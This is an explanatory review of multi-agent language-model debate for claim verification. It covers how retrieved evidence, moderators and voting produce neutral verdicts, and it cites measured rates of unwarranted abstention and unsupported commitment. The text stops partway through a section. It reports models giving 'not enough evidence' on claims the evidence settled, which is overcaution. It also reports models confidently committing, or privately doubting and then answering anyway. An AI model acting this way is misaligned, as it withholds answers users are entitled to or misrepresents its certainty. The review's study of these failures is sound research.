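# Multi-Agent Debate with Insufficient Evidence: Why Agents Default to Non-Committal Answers, and What This Does to Accuracy and Calibration

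## How debating agents use retrieved evidence and reach a verdict

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's arguments and may revise their answers before the system gives one final answer. Each agent is a running copy of a model with its own instructions. Developers have applied the procedure to arithmetic, exam questions and checking factual claims against documents from the web. When checking claims, a system can also give a neutral verdict, either by answering "not enough evidence", "conflicting evidence" or "unknown", or by abstaining. Debate systems sometimes give neutral verdicts even when the documents would have supported a decision. How this happens depends largely on what the agents read and which component produces the final verdict.

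### From first answers to a final answer

A debate runs in rounds. Each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasons. The program that runs the debate then copies these answers into the other agents' prompts and asks each agent for an updated response. An agent may keep its answer, criticize the others' reasoning, or switch. The exchange repeats for a set number of rounds or until it produces nothing new. In some designs, a moderator agent then reads the debate and gives the verdict. Others combine the agents' answers with a rule, such as a majority vote.

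*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate before a judge as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent won. Because one agent's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose flaws in the opposing case. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge must pick a winner and cannot call the question undecided. Irving and colleagues also noted that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

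Five years later Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, dropped the judge and had copies of one model revise their answers after reading each other's. In one example, the agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the second solution, the first agent corrected its ruby count but made a mistake on the emeralds and got 560. After one more exchange, both agents answered 595. With three agents and two rounds, a ChatGPT model of the time solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *Do More Roles or Larger Models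 Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, point out that the agents in these experiments worked from the model's memory, not from supplied documents. They add that in later controlled comparisons, most of the benefit of debate came from the vote over the first answers.

The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) lists majority votes, weighted votes, averages of numerical answers, consensus, and evaluation by a judge as ways to end a debate. The consensus protocols in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) prompt the agents to converge until more than half, more than 66%, or all of them agree. Its voting protocols keep several solutions open and let agents cast a single vote, rank the solutions, approve as many as they like, or divide up to 25 points among them.

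### Retrieval, and how evidence falls short

Retrieval gives the agents documents to read. The system turns the claim into a search query, ranks the passages in a collection by shared words, similarity of meaning or both, and copies the best few into the prompt. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built and analysed a fact-checker that gets at most 40 candidate passages from each search. From these, the program selects a packet of no more than eight passages and 16,000 characters, and the model that gives the verdict reads only the packet. A packet this small can hold only a tiny fraction of a large collection. In one widely used collection of web pages for fact-checking, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the average claim comes with 955 documents of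 about 6,100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), or nearly six million tokens in total.

The evidence in the packet may or may not settle the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Their test uses only the question and the text, so a context can pass it while supporting a false answer. A somewhat stricter definition is useful for studying neutral verdicts, in which evidence is sufficient if a competent reader could reach the correct verdict from it without guessing.

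Evidence is most plainly insufficient when the search finds nothing relevant to the question. More deceptively, the search may return evidence that looks relevant because it names the right person or event but doesn't answer the question. The AVeriTeC task deliberately includes such evidence. Its organisers ran searches with altered names, dates and events and added the results to each claim's collection.

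Evidence can also be partial. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with the made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it requires three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word the last passage shares with the claim is "France", so a search using the claim's wording can easily miss it. A packet with only the first two passages is entirely on topic but doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

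Outdated or contradictory evidence is harder to handle because the packet then contains one or more answers. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected Google results for 458 queries and had experts label how the sources disagreed. Sources on the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. The sensible response is to prefer the newest figure, and a neutral verdict would miss an available answer. Sources on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes disagreed in substance, so a summary of both sides is appropriate. Some contradictions are only apparent. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, give the example of Michael Jordan's birth year, where 1963 and 1956 are both correct because one document is about the basketball player and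 another is about a professor. They then added a document with the false year 1998.

Insufficient context is common, at least on hard benchmarks. Joren and colleagues used an automatic rater on a sample of items from Musique, a set of questions that require several linked facts, and it classified the context as insufficient in 55.4% of them.

### Claim verification and its four verdicts

The main test bed for neutral verdicts in debate is claim verification, where agents decide whether a claim holds given some evidence. It suits this purpose because "not enough evidence" is one of the official answers, and a human reference verdict is available for comparison. The dataset that appears most often is *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), built from 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. For each claim, one annotator broke the fact-check into questions,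 answered them from web sources and chose a verdict. Another annotator, who saw only those questions and answers, chose a verdict independently. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and claims on which they still disagreed were excluded.

The table gives the four verdicts' shares of the original development and test sets, and of the 1,215 newer claims that Schlichtkrull and colleagues added in 2024.

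| Verdict | Meaning | Development | Test | Added 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence supports the claim | 24.4% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim | 61.0% | 62.0% | 66.5% |
| Not enough evidence | The evidence leaves the claim, or part of it, open | 7.0% | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| Conflicting evidence / cherry-picking | Sources disagree, or the claim is true but misleading | 7.6% | 6.3% | 4.1% |

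About three in five claims are labelled "refuted", because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check. A program that answered "refuted" to every claim in the development set would score 61%, while one that always answered "not enough evidence" would score 7%. Any drift towards neutral answers therefore lowers scores heavily on this dataset, partly because of its mix of claims.

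Deciding between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" takes judgement. Many fact-checking organisations mark a claim false when nothing supports it, but under the AVeriTeC guidelines annotators choose "not enough evidence" in that case, unless the claim is very unlikely. The claim that Shakira is Canadian counts as refuted because so much is on record about her and none of it mentions Canada. The claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence gets "not enough evidence", because an earlier one might have left no trace online. The claim that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown gets the same label. "Refuted" would have been right if the annotator had been able to read the government's regular announcements and had found no shutdown among them, but the usual channels did not publish in English.

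The reference verdict also reflects the evidence the annotators had, and a debate system that does its own searching may find much less. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked 20 development claims by hand, Google results for the claim and for machine-written questions contained useful evidence for only 9. Searching with the annotators' own questions would have raised this to 16. The sample is tiny and the question-writing model is old, but for the 11 claims where the first set of searches found nothing useful, a system would be scored against a reference verdict that its retrieved evidence could not justify.

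### Two layouts, and where neutrality enters

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, sort debate systems by the agents' incentives. In competitive debate, each debater defends an assigned position and tries to convince a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, peers who may start from different answers work towards a shared one.

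*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DebateCV, a competitive design for claim verification. One debater affirms the claim, another refutes it, and both read the same evidence set. In each round, the affirmative side opens and the negative side rebuts. A moderator then summarises the round, notes what evidence is missing, and decides whether another round is worthwhile. The debate stops when the arguments begin to repeat, or after three rounds. The moderator then picks one of the four AVeriTeC verdicts and writes a justification.

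Each debater in this design must defend a side, so only the moderator can give a neutral verdict, which it can do from the first round. Under its instructions, "supported" requires evidence that *fully* supports the claim and "refuted" requires evidence that *directly* contradicts it, so a moderator that takes the adverbs literally will label a strong but incomplete case "not enough evidence". Sometimes that label is correct. On the claim that Premier Daniel Andrews of Victoria sold water rights to China, both debaters argued from indirect signs, such as trade agreements and existing Chinese ownership of water entitlements. The moderator answered "not enough evidence", as did the human annotators.

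Peer debate has more points at which an agent can become neutral. Any agent can give a neutral first answer if the prompt allows one, and any agent can switch to neutral after reading the others' answers. Agents can also avoid committing without labeling their answer neutral. When Du and colleagues had agents write biographies of computer scientists, the agents tended to disagree on facts the model was unsure of and then leave those facts out. The agents were also fairly "agreeable", which Du and colleagues tentatively attributed to the models' training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

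The aggregation rule can also produce a non-committal verdict. In one procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a model reads the same evidence five times in different orders and the system returns the majority verdict, or "not enough information" if there is a tie. This procedure involves voting without debate, but the same rule can decide a debate among peers. If two readings give "supported", two give "refuted" and one gives "conflicting evidence", the system returns "not enough information" although no reading produced that verdict. In a second procedure from the same study, two agents propose quoted findings, a third audits them, and program code derives the verdict. If the auditor's reading confirms none of the findings, the code abstains.

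Checks on the final verdict can have the same effect. In their retrieval study, Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judging model had the right passage, marked it as refuting the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, a validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". Someone who saw only the output would think the model was being cautious because it had too little evidence.

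### A two-round debate on thin evidence

Here is an invented example of the competitive layout. Someone claims in September that the town council of Eastmere has banned petrol leaf blowers, and the search returns two passages. The first, from a local newspaper in March, reports that the council will consider the ban at its April meeting. The second, an undated page from a garden-equipment shop, does not name Eastmere but recommends electric models "now that towns along the coast are restricting petrol ones".

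In the first round, the affirmative debater argues that the ban was on the council's agenda and that neighbouring towns have acted, so Eastmere very probably did too. The negative debater replies that the council may have considered the ban without adopting it, and that the shop's page could refer to any town on the coast. The moderator records that both sides agree the ban was proposed but neither has cited a vote, and asks for another round.

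In the second round, the debaters can only argue further from the same packet. The affirmative debater points out that no passage reports the proposal's defeat. The negative debater answers that no passage reports its adoption either, and that a ban affecting every household with a garden would have made the news. The moderator finds no new evidence, judges that the arguments have begun to repeat, and returns "not enough evidence" because nothing in the packet records the council's decision.

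The negative debater's last argument has some merit, but its strength depends on facts outside the packet. If Eastmere publishes every council decision and the April list shows no ban, the AVeriTeC guidelines would allow "refuted". If it publishes decisions irregularly, the ban's absence from the list is only weak evidence. A further search might also have found the meeting's minutes, which could record a vote for or against the ban. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the moderator judged the evidence correctly or left a claim undecided that it could have decided.

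## When a neutral verdict is justified and when it is a failure

Whether a neutral verdict is a mistake depends on the evidence the system had. In the Eastmere example, "not enough evidence" was a reasonable verdict on the two passages in the packet. If the packet had also included the minutes of the April meeting, the same verdict would have been an error.

A neutral verdict is a *warranted abstention* when the available evidence does not settle the question. The *non-committal default* is a tendency to return neutral verdicts whether or not the evidence would support a decision, as He and colleagues report for moderators without special training. Detecting this tendency requires counting neutral verdicts in both a set of cases with sufficient evidence and a set without it, because a single verdict cannot show a tendency.

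### Two errors and their rates

| | System commits to an answer | System gives a neutral verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence sufficient** | Supported decision | Unwarranted neutrality |
| **Evidence insufficient** | Unsupported commitment | Warranted abstention |

A supported decision can still be wrong, because a system can misread good evidence. The table records only whether taking a side was reasonable. Each error has its own rate:

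- Unwarranted neutrality rate = neutral verdicts on sufficient evidence ÷ all cases with sufficient evidence
- Unsupported commitment rate = commitments on insufficient evidence ÷ all cases with insufficient evidence

A count of "not enough evidence" answers doesn't separate claims that lack sufficient evidence from claims that have it. Suppose two systems check the same 100 claims, 60 with sufficient evidence and 40 without, and each returns 45 neutral verdicts. Their counts are equal, but one system may have returned more of its neutral verdicts on claims with sufficient evidence.

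| | Neutral on the 60 sufficient | Neutral on the 40 insufficient | Unwarranted neutrality | Unsupported commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | 7 | 38 | 12% | 5% |
| Evasive system | 27 | 18 | 45% | 55% |

The cautious system gives nearly all its neutral verdicts to claims that the evidence leaves open. The evasive system gives neutral verdicts to 45% of those claims and 45% of the claims that the evidence settles, as it would if it assigned them at random.

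A rise in the count is just as ambiguous. The system may have become better at noticing gaps in the evidence, or its commitment threshold may have risen, so that evidence must seem stronger before it takes a side. A higher threshold reduces unsupported commitment but increases unwarranted neutrality. To reduce both, the system needs better discrimination, the ability to tell sufficient from insufficient evidence.

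*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to act and when not to. It has 263 pairs of tasks for agents that operate software tools, for example to cancel a flight or send an email. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 25%.

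Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest combined scores, 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Some of the failures to act may reflect trouble with the tools rather than reluctance, but the two models reached nearly the same score with different mixes of errors, so even a good combined score can't replace the two separate rates.

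### Answers that resemble the default

An answer can be hedged and still take a side, as in "The claim is probably true, though the article is undated." Researchers differ on whether such an answer counts as an abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from answering directly, including caveats and partial answers. Liu and colleagues require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. Under their rule, an agent has not properly abstained if it voices doubts but still acts, or if it stops silently. For a debate system with fixed verdicts, the natural place to draw the line is the label it returns. "Supported, with reservations" is then a commitment, though the reservations matter for calibration.

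A verdict of "conflicting evidence" takes no side on the claim, but it is a definite finding about the evidence that a reader can check. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge is instructed to give this verdict only if some passages establish the claim, others contradict the same assertion, and nothing in the packet resolves the disagreement. The judge must cite both sides, and must answer "not enough information" when evidence is merely missing or partial. A conflict verdict is justified when it meets these conditions, but not when the packet contains the means to resolve the conflict, such as a newer figure that replaces an older one.

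Agents also miss real conflicts. In one task from Liu and colleagues, an agent had to confirm that a document was the approved 2024 version, but the file's own data gave 2024 while the official registry gave 2025. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of their eight categories, with an average paired score of 28%. The models usually completed the ordinary version of such tasks and also went ahead on the conflicting version.

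A neutral answer can also specify what is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. An owner who hears "That depends on the dog's weight" knows what to supply. In the Eastmere case, the program could use the answer "the packet has no record of the April vote" to decide what to search for, and anyone could check it against the passages. A bare "not enough evidence" doesn't identify anything to search for or check. A specific neutral verdict can still be wrong, however, because the missing detail may not be needed to reach a verdict.

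### Measuring sufficiency for single models

To fill in the table, someone has to label the evidence in each case as sufficient or insufficient. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts, then tested whether a model could do the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. A simple check for whether the known correct answer appeared in the text matched them 81% of the time.

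Even a rater this accurate distorts small rates. About 6.5% of the contexts that Gemini labeled sufficient were actually insufficient. If the same held on another dataset, a system that behaved perfectly would abstain on those cases and appear to have an unwarranted neutrality rate of 6.5%.

Joren and colleagues used this rater to sort the answers of several 2024 models on three question-answering datasets. When the context was sufficient, the models generally answered wrongly more often than they abstained. When it was insufficient, they abstained more, but they also gave more wrong answers. Retrieval made the models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, going from 34.4% to 31.2%.

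The leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Some of these questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance. In other cases the model already knew the answer or could fill gaps in the documents from memory. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose these correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. When the model abstained on the riskiest questions, the share of its remaining answers that were correct rose by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and dataset. A correct answer from memory is good enough for a quiz, but a fact-checker who must show readers the evidence has more reason to treat it as an error.

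*AbstentionBench* focuses on questions that call for abstention, including those with false premises, missing context or no known answer. It has more than 35,000 of them, drawn from 20 datasets. Its main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. If a model must either abstain or commit, recall is one minus the unsupported commitment rate.

Across the 20 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained on average 24% less than comparable models without it. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to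 Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models recognise internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. A model may therefore be better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones than its final answers suggest.

The benchmark is less informative about unwarranted neutrality. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high. But precision depends on the mix of questions. The evasive system in the example above has a precision of 18 out of 45, or 40%, which equals the share of claims with insufficient evidence. If 90 of the 100 claims had insufficient evidence, its precision would be 90%, but it would still abstain on 45% of the claims it could have decided.

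An agent that can keep searching also has to decide when to stop. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, measured whether search agents answer if and only if their evidence is good. After each search, a rater gives the results one point for being clear and one for being sufficient. The evidence state *E* is the total, so only *E* = 2 counts as good. The calibration error for one run is

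CE = Σₖ P(*E* = *k*) × |P(answer | *E* = *k*) − π\*(*k*)|, for *k* = 0, 1, 2,

where π\*, the ideal policy, is 1 for *k* = 2 and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all runs. Written out, the sum becomes

CE = P(answer and *E* < 2) + P(no answer and *E* = 2).

This score adds the two errors in the table, counted over the turns of a run. Despite its name, it does not use the agent's stated confidence. Calibration more commonly means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right.

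Shao and colleagues applied the measure to 28,493 runs on seven question-answering datasets, with GPT-4.1-mini as the rater. They compared four agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, against Qwen 2.5 7B prompted with and without worked examples. The table shows Qwen under both prompts and two of the trained agents.

| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
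|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| ASearcher (trained) | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 (trained) | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

Training made premature answers much rarer, with an average rate of 35.3% across the four trained agents. Yet Search-R1, which withholds answers far more often, has almost the same calibration error as the untrained model with examples, which answers far too early.

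The score also varies little given how much the agents differ. One likely reason is that it counts every further search after good evidence has arrived as an error, even if the agent is only double-checking. Search-R1 answered on only 8.5% of the turns on which it had good evidence, and ASearcher on about 19%. The evidence labels are still informative, since the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered on good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without support. But even with evidence labeled "sufficient", most of their answers were wrong.

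In all these studies of single models, the more conspicuous problem is that models commit to answers without enough evidence. The models are mostly small or from 2024 and early 2025, and question answering encourages commitment more than a list of verdicts that includes "not enough evidence" does. In claim verification, single models can lean toward neutral verdicts instead, as the next case shows.

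### Cases that turn on the standard of proof

Pavlíček and colleagues, who compare fact-checking procedures on fixed evidence, describe a claim that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque were jailed for eight months. In the only relevant passage of the evidence, an unnamed pair shouted abuse at a man, threw rashers of bacon at him, and each got eight months at Blackfriars Crown Court. A judge running on a model with about 9 billion parameters returned "supported" and called the missing names a minor gap. A judge running on a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family returned "not enough information" because nothing linked the named men to the event. The human annotators had labelled the claim "supported".

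The annotators have a reasonable case, because the details are so unusual that the passage and the claim almost certainly describe the same event. But the passage would fit equally well if the claim named two other men, which supports the 27B judge's verdict. If the point is to check who committed the offence, the passage provides no evidence. The instructions also favoured the stricter reading, since they required evidence for the whole claim and barred the judge from filling gaps from memory.

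The 27B judge's neutral verdict is unwarranted according to the annotators' label but warranted under the judge's instructions. The same judge answered "not enough information" on 59 of 105 claims that annotators had labelled "supported". Someone would have to read those claims to tell how many of the answers were failures of judgement and how many came from a stricter standard than the annotators used.

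Defining sufficient context also requires deciding which inferences to allow. Joren and colleagues give the example of being asked which country Ali lives in, with a text that includes only the fact that Ali lives in Paris. This is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, they call it sufficient, because it is then "almost certain" that Ali lives in France. A judge who accepts near-certainty here has some reason to accept the bacon passage too.

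The standard still matters when a system cannot give a neutral verdict. Prediction markets, where people trade on future events, need someone to decide afterwards what happened. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave this job to three models on 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text, GPT-4o in its tables). They had to answer yes or no from up to ten sources, using their "best judgment" if the evidence was ambiguous. This rule prevents unwarranted neutrality, but it makes every answer on insufficient evidence an unsupported commitment.

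One question was whether the S&P 500 index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. All ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The three models correctly reasoned that a forecast cannot show that the index passed that level, and all of them answered no, but the index had passed it. If a neutral verdict had been available, the same reasoning would have led them, rightly, to abstain.

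Another question asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that the bill had become law, so all three models again wrongly answered "no", using it to mean "not proven".

Agreement among the models did not rule out such errors. They agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on about 114 of them. They were right 97.9% of the time when they agreed with high average confidence, compared with 75.4% when they agreed with low confidence, so their confidence reflected some of the doubt that a yes-or-no answer could not express. Kota recommends adding abstention as a third answer. The oracle service UMA already uses a bot that can reply "Too Early" when evidence is insufficient.

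Accuracy was 76.1% when the models read one another's reasoning and answered again, compared with 82.9% for a majority vote over independent answers. Kota attributes the drop to persuasive but wrong arguments. However, only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so most of the gap must have existed before the models saw each other's work. One possible explanation is that the first-round prompt in the debate version told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided". The other version did not have this restriction. The experiment did not test this difference separately, but a stricter standard could well produce more wrong answers when models have no neutral verdict to choose if they are unsure.

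Whether evidence is sufficient thus depends partly on an agreed standard of proof. Some evidence, such as a record of the index's closing prices or the minutes of the Eastmere vote, meets any reasonable standard. For much other evidence, the error rates depend on which inferences the people running the test allow. A fact-checker might reasonably accept the bacon passage as support for the claim, but a newspaper's lawyer deciding whether to print the two names should not.

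## What experiments show about debate and neutral verdicts

Experiments document fairly well that moderators without special training default to non-committal answers, although most of the measurements come from one system. The evidence for peer debate is weaker. Peers often answer "unknown" and then stick to it, but the available studies rarely establish whether the peers had enough evidence to give a better answer.

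### A moderator between two debaters

The most direct measurements come from DebateCV, which uses two opposing debaters and a moderator. He et al. tested it on the 500 claims of the AVeriTeC development set under three conditions. The agents saw the claim with the evidence human annotators had used (gold), with the results of an automatic search (retrieved), or with nothing else (no evidence). GPT-4o-mini played both debaters, and the moderator was either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, each moderator model also checked the claims by itself, reasoning step by step from the same evidence.

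These are the accuracies in the 2025 version of *Debating Truth*, with moderators that had no special training:

| Evidence | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o moderating | Llama 3.1 alone | Llama 3.1 moderating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 64.2% | 75.8% | 61.4% | 68.6% |
| Retrieved | 52.2% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 53.4% |
| None | 34.4% | 41.6% | 25.8% | 46.0% |

Debate scored higher under every condition. But with retrieved evidence, Llama gave false neutral verdicts about twice as often when it moderated a debate as when it worked alone. A verdict counts as false if the human annotators chose a different label. The rate of false "not enough evidence" verdicts rose from 4.5% to 9.4%, and the rate of false "conflicting evidence" verdicts rose from 12.6% to 26.2%.

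Accuracy and false neutrality can rise together because a system can also be wrong by taking the wrong side. The published rates allow a rough count of each kind of error. The usual false positive rate for a label is the share of claims with some other reference label that wrongly receive it. If He and colleagues used this definition, the 500 verdicts divide as follows:

| Verdict on retrieved evidence | Llama 3.1 alone | Llama 3.1 moderating |
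|---|---|---|
| Correct | 228 | 267 |
| Wrong and neutral | about 79 | about 165 |
| Wrong "supported" or "refuted" | about 193 | about 68 |

Debate roughly doubled the number of wrong neutral verdicts but cut wrong commitments by almost two thirds. Both kinds of error count equally toward accuracy, so debate produced a net gain of 39 correct verdicts. Neutral verdicts made up about 29% of the single agent's errors and 71% of the moderator's. These counts include a few cases in which the system confused the two neutral labels.

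Debate can also correct a neutral verdict. One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a US Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. Most of the evidence gave that date, but some gave October 27, and a single agent answered "conflicting evidence". In the debate, the negative debater argued that "confirmed" could refer to the day she took up her duties, October 27, which exposed the ambiguity behind the apparent conflict. The moderator replied that the claim was about the confirmation itself and correctly answered "supported".

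### How many of the false neutral verdicts were unwarranted

He and colleagues conclude that the untrained moderator tends to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence is sufficient. Their false neutral rates don't quite establish this, because they were measured on retrieved evidence, while the reference labels are based on the annotators' evidence. If the search missed the decisive document, a neutral verdict would count as false even though abstaining was warranted. Poor retrieval clearly mattered, since the Llama moderator's accuracy was 15 points lower on retrieved evidence than on gold evidence. False neutral rates on gold evidence would be more informative, but the 2025 version doesn't report any.

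Poor retrieval alone can't explain the increase, however, because the single agent read the same documents. Either the moderator required stronger evidence before taking a side, or the debate helped it identify real gaps in the evidence. Its neutral verdict on the claim about Australian water rights fits the second explanation, since the single agent had wrongly refuted that claim on indirect evidence. The total number of false neutral verdicts isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributed.

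The no-evidence condition is useful because almost any "supported" or "refuted" verdict in it goes beyond the evidence. The Llama moderator got 230 of the 500 claims right (46.0%). Only 73 claims have a neutral reference verdict, so it must have correctly answered "supported" or "refuted" on at least 157 claims without any documents. By the same reasoning, Llama alone did so on at least 56.

The debaters may have remembered some of these claims, which were several years old, or the moderator may have guessed "refuted", the most common label. Either way, the moderator gave many neutral verdicts on claims that the annotators had decided, and took sides on many claims when it had no evidence to read. This pattern resembles the evasive system in the previous section more than the cautious one, and a higher commitment threshold alone wouldn't produce it.

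### A stronger single agent

The single agent in this comparison was weak. He and colleagues also tested a copy of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on fact-checkers' verdicts. Working alone on retrieved evidence, it scored 70.2%, while the debate with an untrained moderator scored 53.4%. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 61%. The debate's gain over an untrained single agent therefore doesn't show that it would improve on a competent one.

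When the moderator was also trained, the debate scored 72.0%, and its rates of false "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" verdicts were only 2.0% and 1.5%. The lean towards neutral verdicts therefore came from the untrained moderator and is not inevitable when two debaters argue.

The finding that debate doubles false neutral verdicts comes from only one small model reading one kind of evidence. He et al. give no neutral rates for the trained single agent, or for GPT-4o in either role.

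### What changed along with the debate

Llama alone and Llama as moderator also differ in other ways. The debate adds a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which selects evidence and argues from it before Llama decides. Llama alone follows a prompt from an earlier fact-checking system, while the moderator's prompt requires it to record "Evidence Gaps" before it fills in a verdict. The debaters' roles also ensure that the moderator reads a case against every claim, however well supported. Any of these differences could increase neutral verdicts even if the exchange of arguments had no effect.

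He and colleagues also tested two arrangements without opposing debaters. In one, three agents checked the claim separately and voted, and in the other, two agents cooperated on an answer. In the 2025 version, with GPT-4o on retrieved evidence, the vote scored 54.4%, cooperation 57.0% and debate 57.4%. Debate beat cooperation by only 0.4 percentage points, so its advantage over a single agent may have little to do with opposing roles. The published neutral rates cover only the single agent and the debate systems, so it is unclear whether cooperating agents would also have drifted towards neutral verdicts.

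The untrained Llama moderator also reached most of its correct verdicts in the first round, and its error rate rose in later rounds. One possible reason, according to He and colleagues, is that the moderator decides whether to continue a debate, so difficult claims tend to get longer debates. Another is that language models tend to perform worse in long conversations. Their breakdown by round counts all errors together, so it can't show whether the later errors were mostly neutral verdicts. After He and colleagues trained the moderator on synthetic debates, its accuracy stayed high in later rounds, which suggests that long debates don't have to lead to bad verdicts.

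### Judges that decide without a debate

Language models that judge evidence without debate often give a definite verdict when the reference verdict is neutral, which is evidence against a simple preference for neutral labels. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested models on 150 AVeriTeC claims with the reference verdict "conflicting evidence". A panel of three models that voted without discussion answered "supported" or "refuted" on 28 of the claims (18.7%), and four models that judged alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. The rates were comparable on claims labelled as having insufficient evidence.

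The judges made these commitments even though the prompt strongly encouraged the neutral label. It listed the conditions for "conflicting evidence", told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side, and included three examples of the label. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

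These results don't contradict each other, because Xu measured unsupported commitments and He and colleagues measured false neutral verdicts. A judge that is bad at telling when a neutral verdict is warranted can make both errors. Xu's results also depend on the benchmark's labels, and nobody has separately measured how reliably annotators assign "conflicting evidence". Still, offering a neutral label is evidently not enough to make a model overuse it.

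Changing only the model can change accuracy a great deal. In the fixed-evidence study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 of 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on only 156, largely because the larger model declined to decide far more often. Both read identical evidence packets, and neither took part in a debate. Because two single judges can differ this much, experiments on debate need to use the same model in both arms. DebateCV does this only for the component that gives the verdict.

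### Unknown answers among peers

The largest body of evidence on debates among peers comes from Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026). *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and general knowledge, using open models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In most of the non-coding tasks, the agents first answered independently and then saw one another's answers, confidence scores and explanations. The debate ended when they agreed or after at most five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the most likely answer.

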